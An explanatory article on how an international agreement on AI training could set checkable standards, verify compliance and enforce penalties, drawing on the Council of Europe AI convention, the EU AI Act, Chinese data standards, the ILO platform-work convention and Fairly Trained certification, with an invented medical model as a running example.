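# International agreements on AI training: standards, certification and enforcement

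## What an agreement on AI training would have to do

An international agreement on AI training would commit states to common rules on how developers build AI models. To be effective, it would also need a way for states to check each other's compliance and a penalty for any state or company that broke the rules. States have made such agreements for nuclear material and chemical weapons. No AI agreement in force in December 2026 appears to have all three elements. The closest is a human rights treaty that has not entered into force. The Council of Europe (2024), an organisation of 46 European states separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius in September 2024.

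People who want such an agreement often call for "ethically trained" AI, but the phrase has no definite, agreed meaning unless it comes with a named, written standard. One person may mean that writers consented to the use of their books, another that the workers who rated the model's answers earned a decent wage, and a third that the finished model refuses to help build a weapon.

### How a developer makes a model

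The models behind chatbots and coding agents consist of parameters and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The parameters are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, and training sets their values. A *training run* is any computation that uses data to produce or change a model's parameters.

The developer first collects the data: web pages, books, computer code, pictures, licensed archives and, increasingly, text generated by other models. Engineers then filter it, because raw web data contains a lot of spam, duplication and private information.

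In *pre-training*, the model works through this material and, at each point in a text, outputs a probability for every word that might come next. (Strictly, these are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The training software then computes a penalty, −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that did come next. A *p* of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a *p* of 0.01 gives 4.6. The software adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across trillions of words. *Compute* is the processing work this takes, counted in arithmetic operations, though people also use the word for the chips that do the work. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

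After pre-training, a model continues text well but answers questions erratically, so developers train it further on feedback. In one common method, paid raters pick the better of two answers. The developer trains a separate scoring model to predict the raters' choices, then adjusts the main model until its answers earn higher scores. An AI model can replace many of the raters by grading answers against principles the developer has written. Developers also use tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing code that has to pass a test.

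Developers then test the model for errors, bias and dangerous abilities, and release it. Some keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them for download, after which anyone can start a new training run on them and nobody can recall them. These stages don't follow a strict order. In the explanatory report on its AI treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) lists eight example stages, from planning to retirement, and notes that developers often go through them more than once.

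Nearly every step raises different ethical questions. Data collection raises questions of consent, copyright and privacy. Pre-training uses a great deal of electricity. Feedback training depends on raters, who may work for low pay and read disturbing material, and it builds somebody's preferences into the model. Testing raises the questions of whether the developer looks for harm at all and what it does after a bad result. Bias can enter at almost any step. The treaty's drafters trace it to developers' own stereotypes, an older model underneath the new system, unrepresentative data and the setting in which people use the system. They also list "technical bias", which arises in the machine learning itself and is not present in the data, so a rule that covered only data would miss it.

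### Standards, audits, certificates, licences and treaty duties

Debates about AI rules tend to run several legal instruments together, though they bind different people.

| Term | What it is | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A written set of requirements. A *training standard* covers how a developer trains a model: data, labour, aims, tests | Nobody, until a law, contract or treaty refers to it |
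| Audit | An examination of the evidence against a standard. The body that does it is the *assessor* | Nobody; it ends in a report |
| Certificate | A formal statement, by a body other than the developer, that a system, company or country meets a standard | The holder, who can lose it |
| Licence | A government's permission to do what its law otherwise forbids, such as selling a certain kind of model | Anyone who wants to do that thing under that government's law |
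| Treaty duty | A promise that states make to each other | The states that joined, known as *parties* |

A treaty on training would therefore reach developers only indirectly. Each party would have to bind the companies under its control, usually by passing a law. The Council of Europe drafters' report describes this duty, in the case of human rights, as an obligation of result, meaning that a state may choose its own means as long as its domestic law ends up in line with what it promised. Two parties to the same treaty can therefore have different laws. A company in a country that never joined has no duty unless it sells into a country that did.

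### Why states might want a common rule, and why they might not

A developer can train a model in one country, hire raters in another and sell access everywhere over the internet, so a government can see very little of how companies make the models its citizens use. Countries with strict rules also fear that others will undercut them. If one country requires consent for training data and its neighbour does not, a developer can train the model next door and sell it back. Alain Berset, the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, who has a treaty to promote, argues in a Council of Europe leaflet that failure to agree on rules will "hand AI to those who answer to no one".

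A country with a large market can partly address this problem without a treaty by making its rules a condition of sale, wherever the model was trained. The European Union has done this, and its rules for AI models became enforceable in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). This works less well for a small country, because developers may skip its market. Even a large country cannot send inspectors into a foreign data centre without the host government's permission. A rule on sales also does not help people harmed by the training if the model is never sold in the country that set the rule.

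States also have reasons to stay out of an agreement. A country that leads in AI may think any common rule would slow it down. Inspections could expose trade secrets or military work. Governments disagree about what the rules should be, including whether a developer may train on copyrighted text without permission, and an agreement that satisfies everyone may be weaker than the rules strict countries already have. The hardest objection to meet is probably the fear that rivals will sign and then cheat, leaving the honest parties worse off than if they had signed nothing. Only *verification*, the means by which parties check that the others comply, can address this fear.

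Some states that are open to regulation also hesitate over international rules. Switzerland has signed the Council of Europe treaty and will host an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. But in November 2026 its government opposed a parliamentary motion for international rules on severe AI risks, though it partly shared the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

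### The five links of an enforceable agreement

An agreement that can penalise bad training needs a checkable rule, an assessor, evidence, a finding of breach and a consequence. An invented case helps show what each involves. A company in country A trains Wren, a model that writes summaries for doctors, and sells it to hospitals in country B. Both countries are parties to an agreement on training. During feedback training, the company used 40,000 patient records, bought from a data broker, without the patients' consent.

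An agreement on AI training would need *checkable rules*. A fair test of a rule is whether two competent people who read the same files would agree on whether a developer had complied. "Respect privacy" is too vague to pass, because a developer could claim to have complied just by deleting names. A checkable rule could forbid developers from training on a person's medical record without that person's documented consent, and require them to keep a list of their datasets with the source of each. However, a developer could obey this narrower rule and still train on pharmacy receipts that reveal the same illnesses.

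Someone other than the company then has to check its training. This *assessor* could be country A's regulator, which may favor a successful exporter, or a private audit firm, which the company pays. It could also be an international body, which would need A's permission to enter the company's premises.

The assessor needs to see the *training record*, the developer's log of data, code, settings and saved intermediate models for the run. Wren's parameters alone are not enough to establish what it was trained on. If Wren recites a real patient's record when a tester prompts it, that is strong evidence, but a failure to recite one shows little, because a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it. The log is better evidence, but the company wrote it and could have left out the broker's files if it wanted to hide them.

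If the records do turn up, a *finding of breach* has to distinguish the company's wrong from the country's. The company broke the rule on medical records, but Country A broke its treaty duty only if it failed to do its own part, for example by never turning the rule into law or by failing to act on a hospital's complaint. The agreement also has to settle who makes the finding. Country A will rarely find itself in breach, and if Country B decides, A will suspect B of protecting its own software industry.

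The *consequence* can likewise fall on the company or on the state. Country A could fine the company, B could bar Wren from its hospitals, and the other parties could impose a *sanction* on A, meaning a penalty or loss of rights for breaking the rules. Undoing the violation is harder than punishing it, because engineers have no dependable way to remove 40,000 records from a trained model. The safe remedy is to return to a version of Wren saved before the records went in and repeat the training without them, which the company can do only if it kept such a version.

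A breach leads to a penalty only if all five links hold. If each link held 80% of the time, independently of the others, about a third of breaches (0.8⁵) would be penalized. In practice the links would not be independent, since a government that appoints a timid assessor will probably also be slow to find breaches. But the calculation shows why an excellent standard achieves little by itself.

### The Council of Europe convention against the chain

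The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the treaty from Vilnius, is a useful test because states have negotiated and signed it. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped draft it, including the United States, Japan and Canada. Each party must keep activities across the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, and must protect democratic processes. It must also have measures on transparency, accountability, discrimination, privacy and reliability, and a framework for managing risk that includes, where appropriate, testing before first use.

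The Council of Europe's AI convention does not yet bind anyone. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, which the Council of Europe (2026) had announced in May. Signatories are not bound until they ratify, and the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the Council's member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states. If all four came in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027. Switzerland's pace suggests a longer wait. It signed in March 2025 and plans to open consultation on the binding part of its AI rules in spring 2027, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung*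 (2026). China cannot sign because it took no part in the drafting. It could join only after the convention enters into force, by invitation and with the consent of every party.

Once in force, the convention would apply in full to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For companies selling on their own account, such as Wren's developer, each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had wanted private actors inside the treaty's scope from the start. The legal scholar Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, connects the treaty's treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it. The declarations in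 the Dutch Treaty Database already differ. Norway will apply the full obligations to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU's declaration covers companies that place systems on the EU market, so if country B were in the EU, it would cover Wren's developer once Wren was sold there. If country A had made Ukraine's choice, the developer might face only a voluntary code at home.

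The exemptions matter even more for training. The convention excludes national defence and does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Nearly all of Wren's training happened before anyone could use it. The explanatory report addresses this gap by saying that a system that later becomes available should "in principle" comply, including in its design and development. On that reading, the convention would apply to the patient records once Wren went on sale. But the report states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, and a model that its developer never released could remain exempt permanently.

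The convention has no checkable rule on training. The drafters describe its principles as "purposefully drafted at a high level of generality", and they did not intend to create any new human rights obligations. The explanatory report mentions records of where data came from and how developers trained on it as one measure that a state might find appropriate. Whether the company wronged the patients would depend on privacy law that A already had. The convention offers the raters even less, because it mentions labour only in its preamble, among wider effects to consider.

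The nearest thing to an assessor is the national oversight body that Article 26 requires each party to set up or designate. The body must be independent and impartial, with the powers, expertise and resources for the work. This is a serious requirement on paper, but the body would oversee the obligations "as given effect by the Parties", so A's overseer would measure Wren against A's version of the rules. The body may also be part of a government department if it is separate enough from the people it oversees. The explanatory report lists audits and certification as options.

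Parties must ensure that risks are documented and that information on systems which could significantly affect human rights reaches the bodies authorised to have it, though they may balance openness against trade secrets and national security. States would have much less evidence about one another than these domestic bodies would have. Each party reports to a Conference of the Parties on what it has done, within two years of joining and periodically after that. No clause gives one country, or anyone it trusts, a right to inspect training records in another.

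Nobody is responsible for deciding whether a state is in breach, either. The Conference can discuss problems and issue non-binding recommendations. If B accuses A of ignoring the patient records, the two must seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means. Any further procedure needs the agreement of both, so A can delay a settlement indefinitely.

The convention sets no penalty for a breach. The Conference can restrict a state's participation only for a serious violation of the Council of Europe's founding principles, or of similar principles if the state is not a member, and breaking the AI rules does not in itself count as one. The patients do somewhat better than country B, because parties must give people affected by an AI system a way to complain to a national authority. The convention allows any party to protect people more widely than it requires, so B can still bar Wren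 from its hospitals under its own law, as it could have done without signing.

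## Turning "ethically trained" into rules that can be checked

The Council of Europe's convention leaves each state to work out what its principles mean for training. A treaty that held companies in different countries to the same standard would have to be far more specific, and its drafters would first have to decide which problem with AI training they wanted to address. "Ethically trained" can mean that the developer obtained its data lawfully or with consent, was fair to the people who label data, kept illegal or harmful material out of the training data, trained the model towards good values and conduct, or tested for danger during training. A developer could meet one of these standards and fail another, for example by licensing all its text but underpaying its raters. Written rules exist for all five meanings, but some are much easier to check than others.

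### Data obtained lawfully or with consent

Under the EU's AI Act, any company that places a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) on the EU market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used to train the model.

EU copyright law allows text and data mining (copying works to analyse them by computer) unless the owner has reserved that right, which is usually called opting out. Once an owner has opted out, the developer needs permission, according to a passage of the Act that the lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) reproduces. Mining a work can therefore be lawful in the EU without the owner's consent, for example when a novelist has never heard of the opt-out.

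Under the European Commission's *Recital 106*, the copyright policy must also cover copying done outside the EU, so that no developer can gain an advantage in the EU market by applying lower copyright standards. Lawyers disagree about whether this works. Copyright is territorial, so a developer that lawfully copied a book in another country has not infringed EU copyright, and a recital explains the purpose of an EU law without creating duties of its own. Early drafts of the EU's voluntary code of practice implied that duties extended outside the EU, but the drafters later removed the references to Recital 106. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reports that the copyright scholar Quintais thought the removal prudent, and suggests that the EU's Court of Justice might eventually have to clarify the issue.

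The duty to publish a summary has a firmer legal basis, because it applies when a developer sells or releases a model in the EU, wherever the copying took place. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* notes that the Act's language on foreign training explicitly mentions only the copyright policy, but the summary duty hardly depends on that language. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must describe the model and its types of data, list the sources, and explain how the developer processed the data. For scraped web pages, the developer must name its crawlers (the programs that collect the pages), give the collection period and list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, though smaller firms can list fewer. Developers of free, open-source models must also publish a summary.

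The template requires much less detail about data from brokers. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a developer that gets a private dataset from a third party, without a commercial licence from the rightsholders, has to name the dataset only if it is already publicly known. Otherwise a general description is enough. If the Act applied to Wren, the invented model trained on patient records from a data broker, the company could probably satisfy the template by writing "medical text from a commercial supplier". Nobody would routinely check what that description covered. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 108*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, is supposed to monitor the two duties without checking copyright work by work. It can still act on complaints or on alerts from a panel of independent experts, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission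 Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

The summaries have been disappointing so far. When enforcement began in August 2026, researchers at Trinity College Dublin had found 39, and none named the specific websites the developer had crawled. Most cited Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, as the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) explains. Some also hedged, as when Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which does not tell readers whether it did. By early December there were 80 summaries, and another 46 models apparently lacked one, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta mostly earned Cs for transparency and between C and D+ for usefulness. The best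 grades went to smaller projects such as France's Pleias and Switzerland's Apertus.

One encouraging sign for regulating training through sales is that a condition of sale can evidently get foreign companies to publish summaries. In August the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but its December list also had summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. This is no evidence that any of them changed how they trained their models. California's disclosure law has had a similarly weak start. OpenAI's and Anthropic's early filings kept to broad descriptions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

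An assessor could do much more with the records that China asks for. *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation in effect since November 2025, has developers log the address of each website they take data from. For data supplied by another organisation, they log the dataset's name and source and keep the contract or licence. For data from users, they keep the users' authorisation. They may not collect data that others have clearly marked as off limits. They need the person's consent or another legal basis for personal information, and separate consent or another legal basis for sensitive information.

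The Chinese standard also gives the assessor a method, an expected result and a rule for the verdict. Wren would fail, because an assessor who asked for the patients' separate authorisations would find none, and one missing result fails that part of the assessment. However, the standard requires a developer that uses foreign data to mix in a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data, and two assessors could easily disagree about what is reasonable. The State Administration for Market Regulation also issued the standard as recommended, not mandatory.

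### Fair treatment of the people who label data

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, adopted the first binding global treaty on work through digital platforms by 406 votes to 8. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that the United States voted against it and the United Kingdom abstained, and that it covers online work such as data labelling and content moderation. The treaty enters into force twelve months after the second ratification.

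The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires states to make sure that platforms pay workers on time and in full, minus lawful deductions. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems monitor or evaluate them. A worker can ask for a written explanation of an automated decision that seriously affects their work, and for a review if the platform withholds money or closes their account. The minimum wage applies only to workers in an employment relationship, and governments need only consider it for everyone else. This matters for data work because platforms often treat their workers as self-employed. States must ensure that workers are classified correctly, based mainly on the facts of the job and the pay, so a label in a contract should not decide a worker's status.

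Before the vote, Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues (2026) asked in *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention* for explicit mention of mental health, limits on non-disclosure agreements, and pay for time that workers spend training, waiting and preparing. The adopted text contains none of these. It protects workers' health in general terms, which may not help much if the job is reading descriptions of violence all day. The lack of limits on non-disclosure agreements would also hinder assessors, since payroll files show the hours a platform paid for, but only the workers can say how long they waited between tasks.

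A bigger gap for an agreement on training is that the convention puts its duties on platforms and on the intermediaries that supply workers, so an AI company that merely buys the labels has none. Each state applies the rules to platforms operating and people working in its own territory, so country A could ratify and Wren's developer could still hire raters in a country that had not. A training standard would have to close this gap itself, for example by requiring the developer to name every labelling supplier and use only suppliers that meet the convention's terms. Assessors would need contracts along the whole chain of subcontractors, pay divided by hours actually worked, records of closed accounts, and interviews that the supplier does not attend. Where no government has ratified, they could use scores from Fairwork, a research project that rates platforms on pay, conditions, contracts,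 management and representation.

China also regulates data labellers, but for the sake of the data rather than the workers. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a companion standard for generative AI services, requires developers to train and test their labellers and bars anyone from reviewing their own labels, but it has no rule on labellers' pay.

### Keeping out illegal and harmful material

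All governments ban some material, so they could probably agree that developers should not train on images of child sexual abuse, for example. A checkable rule needs a list of what to exclude and a limit on how much of it can remain. The Chinese standards have both. The developer samples each source before and after collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The developer then filters all the remaining data.

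The limit applies to each source, which leaves room for dilution. A website fails if a fifth of its content is illegal, but if it makes up a tenth of a larger public dataset that is otherwise clean, the dataset passes because only 2% of it is illegal. The filter then has to catch the illegal content that remains. An assessor would therefore want the filter, the sampling results for each source, a list of rejected sources, and a way to take new samples of the filtered data.

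The EU's summary requires the developer only to describe its measures against illegal content, and that description can be incomplete. According to the AI Accountability Lab, the section on removing illegal content in xAI's summary for its Grok model does not mention child sexual abuse material.

### Values and conduct

Nearly every government has endorsed some statement of AI values. The 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, unanimously adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) in November 2021, as Kaushik (2021) reports, though the United States was not a member then. The recommendation is not binding, but states must report regularly on what they have done to implement it, according to the Polish National Commission for UNESCO. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) takes a project team through questions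 on matters such as fairness, privacy and human oversight. Two assessors would find it much easier to agree that a team had completed the form than that a model was fair.

IEEE 7000, a standard published in 2021 by the engineers' professional body IEEE, describes how a team should ask affected people what they care about, rank the answers and turn them into design requirements. It does not prescribe the values themselves. An assessor can trace a requirement back to an interview. But two companies could both follow the process carefully and end up with opposite requirements because they asked different people.

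The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI publish their own descriptions of how their models should behave, called a "constitution" and a "Model Spec" respectively, and use them in training. These are more specific than anything UNESCO has written, and an assessor could turn many of their passages into test questions. A certificate would have to name the version used, because the company can rewrite its text at any time.

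An assessor needs two kinds of evidence about a model's values. The developer's principles, instructions to raters and scoring model show what the developer was aiming for, but not whether training succeeded. Tests on the finished model show how it behaves, but only in the situations tested.

China's data standard requires developers to align their models using data that fits "human values or ethics". The assessor checks whether the developer's policy contains this requirement and whether its records explain how it chose the data. These checks are easy enough that two assessors would agree almost every time, but they cover only the developer's paperwork, not whether the data fits those values. The standard describes a mechanism for finding and dealing with data that conflicts with human values, but makes it optional.

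### Training agents to obey a treaty

States could also write a treaty for AI models to follow. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, proposes this for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A treaty-following agent would carry out its government's instructions but refuse any action that violated a designated treaty. For example, if two states had agreed to limit their purchases of AI chips, an agent that handled purchasing for one of them would refuse to place an order that exceeded the limit. Developers would train the agent on the treaty text much as they now train models on a company constitution.

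The idea becomes more attractive as governments hand more of their work to AI agents. A state could then make a more credible promise, because its own software would refuse to break it. The state might also need to disclose less of its daily activity to rivals. Such disclosure is a serious obstacle to any treaty that touches on security.

The agent would have to interpret the treaty, and treaties are often vague because negotiators could not agree on clearer language. The article considers two solutions. Agents could apply the ordinary international rules for interpreting treaties, or the parties could write special rules into the treaty and set up a body to settle disputes. If an agent still breaks the treaty, the article favours treating its actions as those of the state that deployed it, without making the agent a legal person. It deliberately leaves aside agents that private companies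 deploy, so its proposals would not cover Wren.

It's less clear how other states would know which agent a government was using. A government could show inspectors a treaty-following agent and give the forbidden jobs to another agent or to people. The proposal would then need much of the intrusive monitoring it was meant to reduce. It also covers only what an agent does, so an agent could obey a treaty even if its developer had trained it on stolen medical records.

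### Safety tests during training

Testing during training lets a developer find a dangerous ability or a bad habit while it can still stop the run or go back to a saved version. China's standard for generative AI services requires developers to treat the safety of a model's answers as one of the main measures of quality during training. It also requires at least 90% of sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks. Because a model could meet this threshold by refusing to answer anything, the developer also needs questions that the model should answer, including some on China's political system, history and religions.

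One method the standard suggests is for a developer to build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model, and then test the model again. If the developer uses the same questions both times, the model may do better only because it has learned them. Assessors should keep their own set of questions that the developer has never seen.

To show that it tested a model during training, a developer would need dated results, each tied to a saved intermediate model that an assessor could test again. It would also need a record of how it responded to bad results, since a developer that finds a problem and ignores it has still done the tests. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated the service standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation. CSET is unsure how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are, because competition among Chinese AI companies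 is fierce.

### Rules on process, outcomes and compute

A process rule specifies what the developer must do during training, such as logging every source. An outcome rule sets a result the finished model must achieve, such as a 90% pass mark. A compute threshold determines which training runs the rules cover.

Outcome rules give developers the most freedom and require the least access. An assessor can often check them by questioning the model, without visiting a data centre. They work for the model's conduct and for some kinds of danger, but they can't establish consent or fair pay, because a model trained on stolen data may behave just as well as one that wasn't.

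Consent and pay therefore need process rules. These rules create evidence at the time, before anyone is harmed, but they encourage box-ticking and require a regulator that can read the files. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements in areas such as data governance and supply chain security.

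Compute thresholds are appealing because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, and two assessors with the same figures will get the same answer. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, falls below this threshold. The World Internet Conference's report defines frontier AI by capability instead of a fixed threshold, on the grounds that the frontier keeps moving. This definition is reasonable, but people can disagree about a model's capability, and nobody can measure it until the model exists.

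Compute is the wrong measure for most ethical questions. Suppose Wren has 100 billion parameters and each of the 40,000 patient records is about 2,000 tokens long. One pass through the records takes 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token for 8 × 10⁷ tokens, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is roughly 1/200,000 of the EU's threshold. A treaty could sensibly use compute to decide who must test for dangerous abilities, but its rules on data and labour should apply to much smaller runs too.

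### Where states disagree

Governments disagree about whether training on copyrighted work needs permission. In the EU, copyright owners can opt out of having their work used. In the United States, a developer accused of copying can argue fair use. Courts decide that defence case by case, based partly on why the developer copied the work and how the copying affects the work's market. Even where the law allows training, it may not allow later uses of the work. According to *Infringing AI* (2024), the EU and UK exceptions cover copying for text and data mining but not later acts such as reproducing a work in a model's output.

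Supporters of consent argue that developers are using authors' work to build products that may compete with those authors, and that an objection made after training comes too late. They also dislike opt-outs because these put the burden on the owner. An owner who doesn't know the name of a company's crawler cannot block it. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that some companies, including Mistral, had still not disclosed the names of theirs.

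Opponents of requiring consent argue that a model mostly learns patterns from a text, much as a reader does, and that learning needs no licence. They also argue that a strict consent rule might leave AI to the companies that can afford to license large archives, and that finding the owners of billions of web pages would be hopeless. That last argument is strong for old forum posts but weak for novels and newspapers, whose owners are easy to find.

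The gap may be narrower than it looks, at least between Europe and China. Under China's service standard, developers are not to collect pages whose owners have refused crawlers through the Robots Exclusion Protocol, a file on a website that lists what crawlers should leave alone. EU law requires developers to identify and respect opt-outs. An agreement could require every developer to obey machine-readable refusals, and an American company could comply without conceding that the fair use doctrine required it to.

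The dispute over values is harder to settle. Chinese developers must filter out risks that include discrimination, terrorism and violations of privacy, a requirement most governments would accept. But the risks also include "harming the national image" and inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology–Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), a translation of the draft data standard, notes that safety here includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

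A defender of the Chinese approach would argue that each country may decide what its own public services say, and that a model trained mainly on foreign text imports foreign assumptions. That second concern presumably explains the rule on mixing in domestic data, and a small country whose language barely appears in the training data has good reason to share it. Governments that start from human rights reply that those rights include the freedom to criticise the state, and that a common standard containing China's full list would make censorship an international duty.

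UNESCO's unanimous vote doesn't resolve this, since governments can agree on "fairness" while meaning different things by it. A treaty could limit its common list to material that every party already bans and leave the rest to national law, so that no party would have to enforce another's political rules. The list would be short, and human rights groups might reasonably complain that it did nothing about domestic censorship.

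### Redrafting "train only on ethically sourced data"

Governance goals have to become concrete claims before anyone can verify them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines this step for cooperation between the two countries. The goal "train only on ethically sourced data" does not define "ethically sourced", so one assessor might pass a developer that obeyed every opt-out, while another might fail it for not asking permission. It does not define "data" either, so the developer could argue that raters' answers or text from another model don't count.

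A better clause would list the acceptable grounds for using data, say what document proves each one, and tell the assessor how to reach a verdict. The Chinese data standard is a good model for the last part. A first attempt might read:

1. The developer lists every dataset it uses at any stage of a training run, with its name, its version or collection date, and its supplier or web address. Raters' answers and text from other models count as datasets.
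2. For each dataset, the developer holds a licence from the owner, proof that copyright has expired, recorded permission from the users who supplied it, or a dated copy of the website's crawler instructions showing no refusal on the day of collection.
3. Medical notes, test results, prescriptions, pharmacy receipts and insurance claims about an individual also require that person's signed consent to training. Removing the name does not change this.
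4. The assessor draws random samples, separately for each stage of training and each supplier, from the files that the training software read. An item passes if the assessor can match it to the list and see the required documents. One failure under paragraph 3 fails the run. Under paragraph 2, the run fails if more than 1% of the items fail.

Wren fails under paragraph 3. A company that switched to pharmacy receipts to learn about the same illnesses would also fail, because the clause names them. Paragraph 4 requires the assessor to check the files because a dishonest developer could leave the broker off its list. It also requires separate samples, because the patient records would make up less than a thousandth of one percent of a 10-trillion-token training set, and a random sample of 1,000 passages from the whole set would miss them more than 99% of the time. If the feedback stage contained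 a million items, the 40,000 records would be 4% of them, and a sample of 100 would catch at least one about 98% of the time.

The drafters should then test whether people who apply the clause separately reach the same answer. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, came fairly close to doing this for the EU's summaries. They broke the template into 242 small questions and scored each answer as sufficient, partially sufficient or insufficient. One person scored each summary, then a second verified the scores with the first. They recorded no disagreement over five summaries, but the second person had seen the first one's answers, so this is weak evidence that two people working independently would agree.

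In a fair trial, two teams would assess the same files independently, and their rate of agreement would be corrected for chance with a measure such as Cohen's kappa: κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is how often the teams agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If each team passes 80 items out of 100, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). Actual agreement on 90% then gives a kappa of about 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The drafters could look at the ten disputed items and rewrite whatever caused the disagreement.

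The redraft has drawbacks. Hospitals that share anonymised records for research would object to paragraph 3, which is stricter than many privacy laws. A government that wants consent for everything would remove the crawler instructions from paragraph 2, while one that relies on fair use might reject the whole paragraph. The parties could settle this by letting each state declare which grounds it accepts, as long as the assessor knows which declaration applies. Two careful assessors might also well agree that Wren had passed even if the data broker had forged 40,000 consent forms.

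## Industry certification of how a model was trained

Fairly Trained, a small non-profit, already certifies that a developer had permission to use its training data, which is part of what the redrafted clause would require. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former Stability AI executive, launched it in January 2024. He had resigned from Stability because the company held that training on copyrighted work without permission was fair use. No law requires the certificate, and developers apply for it to show to customers.

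### How Fairly Trained certifies a model

Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* allows any company, organisation or product that offers generative AI (models that produce text, images, audio or video) to apply for certification. Applicants can submit their whole organisation or a single model. Customers need to know which was certified, because a company with one music model trained on licensed data and four models trained on scraped data could truthfully advertise a certificate.

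All the training data must fall into one of four categories:

- data that a supplier with the necessary rights provided for training, under a contract
- data under an open licence that suits the use
- data in the public domain worldwide
- data that the developer fully owns

The word "worldwide" makes the public domain category strict. *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is out of copyright in Britain but not in the United States, so a developer would need a licence for it even if the training took place in London. The contract category is looser. A licence from a record label or a stock image library counts as consent if that organisation itself licenses work from creators. A singer who signed with a label in 1995 may therefore be counted as consenting to AI training even if nobody asked her.

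The same conditions apply to any outside model the applicant builds on or uses to generate synthetic data. This is probably the hardest condition for a start-up to meet, because many small companies begin with a large model that someone else has published for download. If the original developer scraped the web, the small company fails certification, however carefully it licensed the songs it added.

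Fairly Trained also refuses to certify any model that relies on fair use or a similar exception, because a developer who needs the exception evidently did not get consent. A model can therefore be lawful in the United States and still be refused. The same presumably applies to a model trained on text that its developer copied under the EU's data mining exception from an author who never opted out. The test has an advantage for an international standard because it doesn't change with the country or the latest court ruling. Governments that rely on fair use might object to it, as they might to the redrafted clause.

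Applicants must have a "robust process" for checking data before they use it, including the supplier's rights to it, and another for recording what data went into each training run. Two assessors could easily disagree about what is robust. The requirements also concern procedures, so a company might describe an excellent record-keeping system without producing many records.

A company applies for certification by filling out a short online form, then sends a full written submission and pays a submission fee. Fairly Trained reviews the submission and may ask for more information. If the company passes, it pays an annual fee, and Fairly Trained re-evaluates the certificate every year.

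The fees depend on revenue. A company that takes in less than $100,000 a year pays $150 to submit and $500 for each year of certification. Any company with revenue above $10 million pays $500 and $6,000. These prices keep the scheme open to small firms, but they also limit how much checking the fees can fund. The first-year maximum of $6,500 might buy a week or two of a specialist's time, which is enough to read contracts and ask probing questions, but not to examine much of a dataset with trillions of tokens.

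The published steps do not include visiting the developer or sampling the files used in training. If a company left a dataset out of its submission, the omission would probably go undetected unless an employee or a lawsuit revealed it. The written submission still has some value, because a company caught lying would have to explain a false written statement to its customers.

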